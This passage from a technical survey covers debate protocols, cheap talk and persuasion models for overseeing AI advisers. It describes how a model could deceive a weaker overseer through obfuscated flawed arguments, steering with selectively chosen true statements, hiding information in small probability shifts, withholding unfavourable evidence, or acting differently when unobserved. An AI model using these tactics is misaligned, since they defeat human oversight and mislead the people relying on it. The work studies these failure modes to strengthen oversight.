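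How much data she needs to learn such a rule alone depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. To come within ε of the best rule's error rate, she needs on the order of d/ε² examples. Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that even with a prover's help she needs at least on the order of √d/ε². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, she needs a million examples to learn alone and at least 10,000 to verify.

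Some classes allow a saving of about this size. Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol in which the data needed grows like √d for rules that answer "yes" when a measurement falls within any of several intervals. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues found classes for which the prover can run experiments of its choice while the verifier checks the result using only random examples. They also proved that, for at least one other class, verifying a rule takes almost as much data as learning one from scratch.

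## Letting two models argue before a weaker judge

A second model that wins by exposing the first one's lies could tell the overseer which of the 1,000 records to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method in which two copies of a model argue and a person decides who wins.

Both models see a question, and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the overseer then picks the model that gave her the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The overseer's verdicts serve as rewards in training, where one model's win is the other's loss. After training, she can accept a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

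"AI safety via debate" uses the example of an overseer asking where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the overseer's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The overseer may change her mind after every statement. The debate stops when the next speaker can't say anything that would change her mind again, so she only has to judge the last point. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up her answer.

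### Narrowing a disagreement to one small claim

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to say how many lie in each half of the current range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Half that Bob picks |
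|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The overseer checks that each split adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. Bob wins because 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, but two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false claim to pick. If she had given the true total, six, her counts could all have been true and Bob would have had no winning move. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the full tree of claims ends in 2^100 numbers, but the debate takes 100 rounds and the overseer tests only one number.

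Halving works for any computation that fits in a limited memory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, so it stops or repeats itself within about that many steps. Alice states what the memory holds at the midpoint and at the end, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. After about 1,000 rounds they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. If both sides play their best, a judge limited to polynomial time can therefore settle any question in PSPACE. She can't settle more than that, because a machine with polynomial memory could work through the tree of possible debates one branch at a time.

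Unlike the sum-check method for a single model, debate still works if the last step is a question that only a person can answer.

The theorem's weakness is that it assumes models with unlimited computing power, since Alice and Bob must be able to say what the memory holds after 2^999 steps to play well. Irving and colleagues also noted that halving fails for processes with random steps, because Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each one looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

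*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with both problems for a narrower class of questions. The honest model in its protocols needs only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. When a step is random, Alice states a probability and both models contribute to the random draw, so neither controls it. But Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that that argument can be far too long to produce even when the version that an AI could judge is short.

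### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right answer whenever the honest side plays its best. This measure doesn't count the total length of the transcript.

The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of 2^20 logic gates (about a million), each combining two bits, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the 20-bit number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The overseer reads those 20 bits, then that gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. If Alice's final answer is false, she must have written a wrong output for at least one gate, because computing every gate correctly would have given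 the right answer.

The same method shortens other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the overseer would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step in it. If the calculation has m gates, the overseer reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits. For a polynomial-time judge, m is polynomial in the length n of the input, so O(log n) bits are enough for every question in PSPACE.

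The converse also holds if PSPACE is given a polynomial-length table that depends only on the length of the input. An overseer who reads a·log₂ n bits has at most about n^a positions she could ever look at, even if each bit she reads determines where she looks next. The models can therefore leave out the rounds she would never look at, and a table of polynomial size can describe her whole procedure. So the functions she can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with such a table.

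If the answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits, or 17 if she may choose them at random and sometimes be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about 20 bits are enough for any problem, but their own method needs more for some problems. If calculating her verdict would take n³ gates, where n is the input length in bits, cross-examination uses 63 bits, which is still only about a dozen words of English.

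The models do nearly all the computation. Alice has to play the underlying debate perfectly and then write out every gate, and Bob has to find an error wherever it is. Both have unlimited computing power and know the overseer's procedure gate by gate, but nobody can write out a person's procedure that way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the overseer would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or did not know the overseer's procedure.

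### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false. To keep picking a false claim as Alice splits the range again and again, he would have to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim and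 lose.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments about factors. But in their physics debates, the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. The judge can't reject an argument whenever Bob says it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument. A judge who checked a random sample of the steps would probably miss a single flaw.

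An expert debater may know that an argument's conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw. She may see the answer quickly through concepts and experience, while an argument that a layperson can follow has a completely different structure. Knowing the answer then doesn't tell her which step of that argument is false.

This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the overseer can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have proofs short enough for a randomized polynomial-time checker to verify. The models could then write out their whole arguments for a checker to verify, without any debate.

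### Estimating probabilities instead of finding errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol, first released in 2025, in which Bob only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. He no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
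2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which implies that the current claim is either true or false.
4. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
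5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the models return to step 2. When the claim is small enough, the overseer's own judgement replaces the random draw and the debate ends.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose a plan is safe only if all 100 of its parts work. One part is broken, and neither model knows which. Alice says the plan is safe. Bob gives that a probability of 0. He assumes exactly one part is broken, so he gives each part a 99% chance of working. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a part and says that 99% is too low. If the part works, she gains 0.01, and if it is broken, she loses 0.99. Since 99 of the 100 parts work, her average gain is zero, even though Bob hasn't found the broken part.

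In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce any pattern in the errors that Alice could exploit. Only a limited number of large adjustments are possible, for much the same reason that Aaronson's Bayesians can only surprise each other so many times.

Now suppose that all 100 parts work, and a dishonest Bob gives exactly the same numbers. Honest Alice picks any part, says that 99% is too low, and gains 0.01. She gains only 0.01 more by telling the truth than she did by lying, and with several layers of such splits the difference becomes far too small to train on.

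Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee to an honest Alice therefore requires the split to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 100 parts, ρ is 100. It is only about 4 for a claim that most of 99 studies support a drug, if 66 of them do. To make that claim false, Bob must suppose that at least 17 of the 66 don't support the drug, so his probabilities for the 66 can average at most 74%, and Alice can gain about 0.26 by picking one of them.

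The main theorem covers debates with d layers of splits. It has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and all her splits are ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η smaller by computing more.

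With ρ = 4 and three layers, an Alice who is always right can secure 1/256, and one who is right half the time can get at most slightly more than 1/512. An unstable argument can make Alice lose a debate she deserved to win, but it doesn't help her win with a lie, because soundness doesn't depend on stability.

"Somewhat more computing power" can mean a very large amount. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims but 2^297 for the 99 studies, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it, because the adjustments in the proof require the true answers.

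The stability condition in effect excludes arguments in which every step has to hold, such as long mathematical proofs, and close calls such as 50 studies out of 99. The formal definition allows them, but with a large ρ, and Alice's advantage is then no better than if Bob had chosen subclaims at random. The completeness guarantee also fails if Alice knows that the main claim is true but can't answer the subclaims.

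In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes says she thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples that originally raised the problem, and that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. Irving agreed and called for experiments. Brown-Cohen and Irving's partial answer is that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. For mathematical subclaims, the 2026 paper suggests using proofs that a computer can check.

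An early version of the stability condition used the probability of each subclaim given others, and the main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability.

### The price in human judgements

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Bob objects and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it. The overseer judges the final subclaim.

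Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, when in fact at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so if Bob checks one at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a false one. If she had claimed only 50 of 99, a single false claim could have overturned her conclusion, and Bob might have had only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Under the rules, Bob objects to such a narrow majority instead of picking a study, and Alice loses even if she was right.

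Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability parameter ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of errors large enough to flip the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all subclaims that meets this condition. In the first example, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 studies gives 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one when Alice's claim is false.

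A debate with d layers has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false claim. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that minimum is 1 in 64, so 293 debates are enough to expose the false claim with 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements.

In this protocol, honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. That guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate has a guarantee only on average, with a Bob fitted to a particular Alice. But here Bob no longer needs to know anything about the subject. He works out the weights from the structure of the argument and rolls dice, which a simple program could do. The protocol is close to the random checks of a single model that Chen and colleagues proposed for robust computations. Li and colleagues show that those checks correspond to giving every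 judgement the same weight.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way of using human judgement is to ask for it. Suppose there are d layers of splits, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. A checker that is right with probability 1 − e must then ask for at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgements, or 58 for ρ = 4, three layers and 95% reliability. This total includes the judgements an honest Bob consults as well as the overseer's own. As with the 1,000 records, some set of answers could flip the conclusion but be unlikely to come up.

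A better protocol would need another source of information, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues also suggest making more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Learning what convinces the judge

In the debates described so far, the models already know how to win. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to learn this from verdicts. In each round, Alice proposes an answer to a question, the models debate it, and the overseer gives a verdict. The models know a set of rules the overseer might be judging by, but not which one she uses, and nobody tells them the true answer. The theory counts how often Alice's answer is wrong.

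Lechner and colleagues first let the two models cooperate to find the right answers. The lowest limit on mistakes that the models can guarantee without randomness is called the debate learning dimension of the set of rules. It equals the number of mistakes an adversary could force by choosing the questions and verdicts, as long as at least one rule in the set is consistent with all of them. If the dimension is infinite, there is no limit on how many mistakes the models may make.

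When the models compete, it matters how Bob's reward counts losses. In one example, a single question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument proves the right answer regardless of what Bob says. If Alice uses the other, weaker argument, the overseer believes whichever answer Bob gives. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins, so she has no reason to change and is wrong in every round.

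A goal of minimising his worst-case losses doesn't stop Bob from agreeing with Alice. In the worst case, she always has a decisive argument and he loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which they call his regret. If Bob minimises regret instead, he argues against Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

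They also give a case in which models that minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating models make at most one mistake. In this case, the overseer's verdict always reveals the answer to one question. Endless other questions have an obvious answer but need a winning argument that Alice can only guess, so she loses half of those debates however well she plays. She could therefore guess at random on the revealing question forever without worsening her worst-case score. If she remembered the first verdict instead, she would make at most one mistake and have the same worst-case score. The example is better evidence against this way of scoring the models than against making them compete.

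The result on wrong verdicts is more worrying for an overseer. If k verdicts are wrong and the dimension is d, any learner must make on the order of kd mistakes for some sets of rules, though a cooperative strategy can keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd. In standard online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each prediction and k of those answers are wrong, the total is k plus smaller terms. Ignoring constants, if the dimension is 10 and a judge gives 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates (1%), models trained on those verdicts could make about 1,000 mistakes (10%), compared with about 140 in the standard setting.

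### What the theorems assume about the judge and the debaters

Most of these theorems assume that the overseer judges the final small claim correctly, or they define the right answer by her judgement. Irving and colleagues recognise that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, but reply that above some level of judging skill, only the models' abilities should limit debate. Whether people reach that level is, they say, an empirical question. They suggest training judges, finding out which kinds of question people judge badly, and taking majority votes, though a majority vote does little about a bias that most of the judges share.

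In the comments on the 2025 summary, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate towards ones that trigger the bias. Irving replied that debate is a fast way to evaluate an enormous calculation made of human judgements. If those judgements are systematically wrong, the calculation may be wrong before any debate starts. He hopes some protocols can tolerate some kinds of systematic error, and considers this a major open problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses an AI judge to supply the rewards, concludes that training also leads models to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless rules, such as word limits, restrict them.

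The debaters must also be about equally capable. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same network for both models and letting each see the other's internal activations. This should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Irving was asked in 2025 about a flaw that only Alice can see, and he said any such protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. This is easier to arrange with two copies of one model than with models from different developers.

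Finally, the guarantees hold for models that play their best, or close to it, and training may not produce such models. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, after which a model that starts lying again wins. They note that training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, and that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo became very strong by playing against themselves. A model might also avoid trying strategies that training would reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore asks for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't missing substantial rewards by avoiding such strategies.

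Even perfect play in a debate determines only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a model can often win with any of several sets of true statements, and it can choose the set that leaves the overseer believing what the model wants about some other question.

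## A speaker who wants a particular outcome

An overseer who knows that the model is steering her can allow for it. Economists analyse such conversations by looking for an equilibrium, in which the model says whatever serves it best given how the overseer will react, and she reacts as best serves her given what the model would say in each state of the world. How much she learns depends mainly on whether the model can prove what it says and whether it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will say.

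### One message that she cannot check

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect report only which of several intervals contains the number it has observed.

Suppose a project needs some fraction θ of a budget, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The model is given θ, and the overseer chooses the fraction y to grant. Her loss is (y − θ)² and the model's is (y − θ − b)², so the model's loss is lowest when she grants b more than the project needs. She knows b, which economists call the bias.

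With b = 0.1, the overseer can't get an exact report. If she believed every number, a model that observed 0.5 would report 0.6. If she corrected for this by subtracting 0.1, it would report 0.7.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the model says only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the overseer grants the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A model that observes θ = 0.3 prefers a grant of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.15 if θ is lower and 0.65 if θ is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

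With more intervals, the model must be indifferent in this way at every boundary. If the intervals on either side of a boundary t have lengths ℓ and ℓ′, the point halfway between their midpoints is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. This has to equal t + b, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.01, the model can distinguish up to seven intervals, the lowest 0.023 wide and the highest 0.263 wide. Low reports are more precise because a speaker who wants more money is easier to believe when it asks for little. Once b reaches 0.25, the model can't distinguish even two intervals, so the overseer learns nothing.

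Seven intervals is the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every message, so the model has no reason to say anything useful. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which parties who keep adjusting to each other reach an informative equilibrium instead.

### What a longer conversation adds

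Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one party has any information. The overseer has nothing to tell the model, but she can contribute randomness.

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) designed two-stage conversations that use this idea. One of them works as follows when b = 0.1.

1. The model says whether θ is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, each party announces a random number from 1 to 9.
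2. If the model said "below", the overseer grants 0.1.
3. If it said "above", they add their random numbers and divide by 9. If the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the conversation ends and she grants 0.6.
4. Otherwise, the model says whether θ is below or above 0.4, and she grants 0.3 or 0.7.

Neither party can influence the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. The risk of an early end deters the model from misreporting. A model that observes 0.2 wants 0.3, and if the conversation were sure to continue, it could get this by saying "above" and then "below 0.4". But the conversation has a 4/9 chance of ending early, which would give the model 0.6 instead. That risk makes the gamble no better for the model than a certain 0.1. The method works only if the overseer stops when the draw requires it, even though she would then like to ask another question.

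Her average squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that it can't fall below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0300 here, however long the parties talk. The error exceeds this limit by a third of the model's loss when θ is 0, so a conversation reaches the limit exactly when the model gets what it wants in that state. Here it wants 0.1, and she grants it.

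| Bias b | Intervals in one message | Error after one message | Limit for any conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 (silence) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 (silence) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Two stages are enough to reach the limit when b is at most 1/8. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed maximum length reaches it. Krishna and Morgan still found informative conversations for biases up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), including biases at which a single message conveys nothing. In these conversations, the model first says whether θ is in a middle range or near one of the ends. If θ is near an end, a random draw decides whether the model may say which. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues proved in *Straight Talk* (2017) that for biases from 1/8 to 1/√8, each additional round improves the best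 conversation in a class that includes Krishna and Morgan's.

The overseer can learn more through a noisy channel than from direct messages. With b = 0.2, a single direct message can only distinguish values below 0.1 from values above it. Suppose the model instead types "low" (below 0.2) or "high" into a program that changes one "high" in sixteen to "low" before the overseer sees it. She then grants 0.2 on seeing "low", because some of those messages started as "high". Reporting a low value now reduces the model's grant by less, so the model does it more often, and her error falls from 0.0608 to 0.0533. Goltsman and colleagues proved that this scheme, which Blume, Board and Kawamura had proposed earlier, reaches the limit for every bias below 1/2. At larger biases, she learns nothing even through the best go-between.

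The overseer would do much better if she could commit in advance to how she will respond. If b = 0.1 and she promises to grant any request up to 0.9, the model asks for θ + 0.1 or 0.9, whichever is lower. Her average squared error is then 0.0087, less than a third of the error that remains after the best conversation. Without a binding promise, she would subtract 0.1 from each request after hearing it, and the model would expect her to do so.

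### Language models with a stated bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the speaker's position. They told each model θ, its bias (from 0 to 0.12) and both parties' payoffs, then asked for a short message. The main prompts were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. Including some further variations, they collected 39,569 messages.

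Under the main prompts, the models generally stated θ + b rather than giving vague reports. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that number. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing about θ) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. (This average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.) Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

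Whether this counts as honesty depends on the listener. The researchers scored the messages with a statistical listener that had learned from past messages how to recover θ. This listener subtracts the bias, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. A trusting overseer would instead grant θ + b, exactly what the model wants. Even so, with b = 0.12 her average squared error would be only 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 after the best equilibrium message. When the bias is small, her error is smaller if she believes a model that exaggerates than if she relies on the vague messages of a strategic one.

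In another variation, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula instead of deriving it, since it is standard and probably in their training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored it, using the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages.

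The hint made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because vagueness doesn't help against a listener that already knows how to interpret their messages. The experiment therefore shows that some models can produce the strategic message but don't do so unprompted. It doesn't show what they would do if that message improved their results, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would test next.

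### Evidence that the model can show or withhold

The overseer is better off if the model can prove what it says. Suppose the model has a test report that scores a plan from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. The model wants the overseer to believe the score is as high as possible. It can show her the report or withhold it, but it can't alter the report.

If she took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, a model with a 6 or more would show the report. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so a model with a 4 or 5 would show it too. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 3, averaging 2, so a model with a 3 would show it, and then so would a model with a 2. In the end she can treat silence as a score of 1. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the study of speakers who can withhold information but not lie goes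 back to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

The argument fails if the model might not have a report to show. Suppose the test was run only half the time, and a model without a report can't prove that it has none. Silence could then mean either that there is no report or that the score was bad. In equilibrium, the model shows scores of 5 and above and hides scores from 1 to 4, and the overseer takes the average score behind silence to be about 4.6. A model whose plan scored 1 benefits from staying silent because the overseer can't distinguish that plan from an untested one. The model that hid the repeated payment requests in the earlier code-change dialogue exploited the same ambiguity.

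*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) adds that unravelling can fail when checking takes a lot of resources or when some important facts can't be checked. It also fails if the overseer doesn't know whether the model wants her to accept or reject the plan. A model that wants her to reject it would hide a score of 10, so silence could mean a very good score or a very bad one. And if she doesn't know that such tests exist, she won't notice that the model hasn't reported a score.

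Mahmud and colleagues studied the mixed case by having five language models exchange claims about job applicants, insurance cases and used cars. The speaker could combine checkable and uncheckable claims, and the listener had a limited budget for checks. Changing what the listener could check affected whether speakers fabricated, exaggerated or left things out. Models that did well as speakers often did worse as listeners.

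When a conversation has several stages, the timing of evidence also matters. Forges and Frédéric Koessler give an example in which an expert does better by delaying proof than in any equilibrium where it must present everything at once.

### Choosing among true statements

Holland and colleagues use a search problem to show how a model can mislead with true statements alone, and the problem can be restated using the faulty components described earlier. Suppose four components in a machine are faulty. Either three come from supplier A and one from supplier B, or the other way round, and both cases are equally likely. The overseer asks the model to name one faulty component. If it names a part from supplier B and she assumes it chose at random from the four, she should raise her probability that B supplied three of them from 50% to 75%. A model whose goal is to make her distrust B can name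 a B part in either case. Its answer will be correct, and any test of the part will confirm it.

In their example from debate, a model wins by showing that a bridge is unsafe, and chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance.

In the debate protocol where Alice states a probability for each random step of a computation, she can use small errors in those probabilities to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. When Δ is below 1/(2400K), where K measures how sensitive the final result is to errors in the steps, an honest Bob has no grounds for objecting. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what it would be if she reported the exact probabilities. The information in the transcript about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps,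 until the fact is no longer in doubt.

That growth is slow. With K = 1, the largest such Δ is about 0.0004, so the guarantee, ignoring constants, reaches a full bit only after nearly six million steps. The problem could still arise, because debate is meant for enormous computations, but it is much less of a concern in a debate of a few hundred steps. A model arguing in ordinary language also has far more choice about what to mention, and the theorem does not measure the effect of that choice.

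Bob can partly remedy this by also objecting to the average error over a window of recent steps, because small shifts in the same direction add up while honest errors tend to cancel out. A window of W steps exposes a steady shift of 1/(150K√W), so with windows longer than 256 steps Bob can catch some shifts that were previously safe. Alice then wins with probability at most 1/150 if she shifts her reports by that much, and at least 3/5 if she is honest and right. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only a steady shift of this kind.

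### Committing to a rule in advance

In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker chooses a rule for what to reveal before it learns the state, and the overseer knows the rule. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, stresses that this is a strong assumption, because the speaker must be able to guarantee that it will follow the rule even in states where it would rather say something else.

Suppose 30 of 100 plans are safe and the model's goal is to get the overseer to approve as many as possible. She approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The model's best rule is to recommend all 30 safe plans and a random 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Each recommended plan is then 50% likely to be safe, so she approves all 60 and makes 30 mistakes. If she had ignored the model and rejected everything, she would also have made 30 mistakes. She has learned that the other 40 plans are unsafe,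 but she would have rejected those anyway.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to many questions at once. The state is a string of n bits drawn from a common prior. The overseer guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The model sees the whole string and scores a point for each bit the overseer guesses is 1, whatever its true value. The model commits to a rule for which signal to send in each state. The overseer knows the rule, sees the signal and makes the best guesses she can. When a bit is exactly 50% likely to be 1, she may guess either way.

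Let R₀ be her expected score from the prior alone. Several rules may be equally good for the model, so let R_max be her highest expected score under any rule that is optimal for it. They proved that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

She can always get at least half the bits right by guessing from the prior, so R_max is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The proof adds the two parties' scores for each bit. If the bit is 0, exactly one of them scores. If it is 1, either both score or neither does. Their combined score is therefore at most n plus the number of 1s, so the more the model can secure for itself, the lower the limit on the overseer's score.

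The model can always get a good score by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing the overseer both strings without saying which is real. Any bit that is 1 in either string is at least 50% likely to be 1 in the real one, so she can reasonably guess 1. If there are 100 bits and each is 1 half the time, their combined score averages at most 150. The model can average 75 this way, which leaves her at most 75. She would average 50 using the prior alone and 100 if the model told her everything.

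If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the model can treat each bit as it treated the plans above. She gains little if the prior is close to independent. For example, if every string is at least 95% as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most 5 points on 100 bits.

Related bits can help her. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26, so the best possible constant is between that and 1.5. But this gain depends on luck, because the model would score just as well by saying nothing. Five of the bits are 50% likely to be 1, so without a message she may guess 1 for all of them. The theorem limits her gain from a model that pursues its own aim perfectly, and it doesn't guarantee any gain.

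Competition between models may help the user. Yachbes and Tardos contrast their single speaker with the setting of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where several models with different aims talk to the same user. If the user's aims are close to some weighted mixture of the models' aims, she can do about as well in equilibrium as with a model that fully shares her aims.

### Which framework fits a trained model

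Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right framework for AI advisers, because an adviser sees the facts before it speaks and can't commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. But before a model sees a particular question, training has already fixed how it responds. As long as its developer leaves it unchanged, the model is in effect committed to a rule, as in Bayesian persuasion.

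The difference is that nobody has told the overseer the rule. She can estimate it from past cases whose outcomes she knows, which is how the statistical listener learned to subtract the bias. The estimate is useful only if the model follows the same rule in new cases. A model that can tell when someone is recording the outcomes could follow a different rule when nobody is. Training may also have produced a rule that isn't optimal for any aim, in which case the equilibrium calculations describe a more consistent speaker than the one she faces.

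Not knowing the model's aims can do more damage than the aims themselves. Suppose the overseer believes that b is 0.1, so she grants 0.15 or 0.65 depending on whether the model says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If b is really 0.3, the model says "above" whenever θ is more than 0.1. Her average squared error is then 0.071, more than twice what she expects but still below the 0.083 she would have without asking. If b is really 0.5, the model always says "above", and her error is 0.106, which is worse than if she had ignored it.

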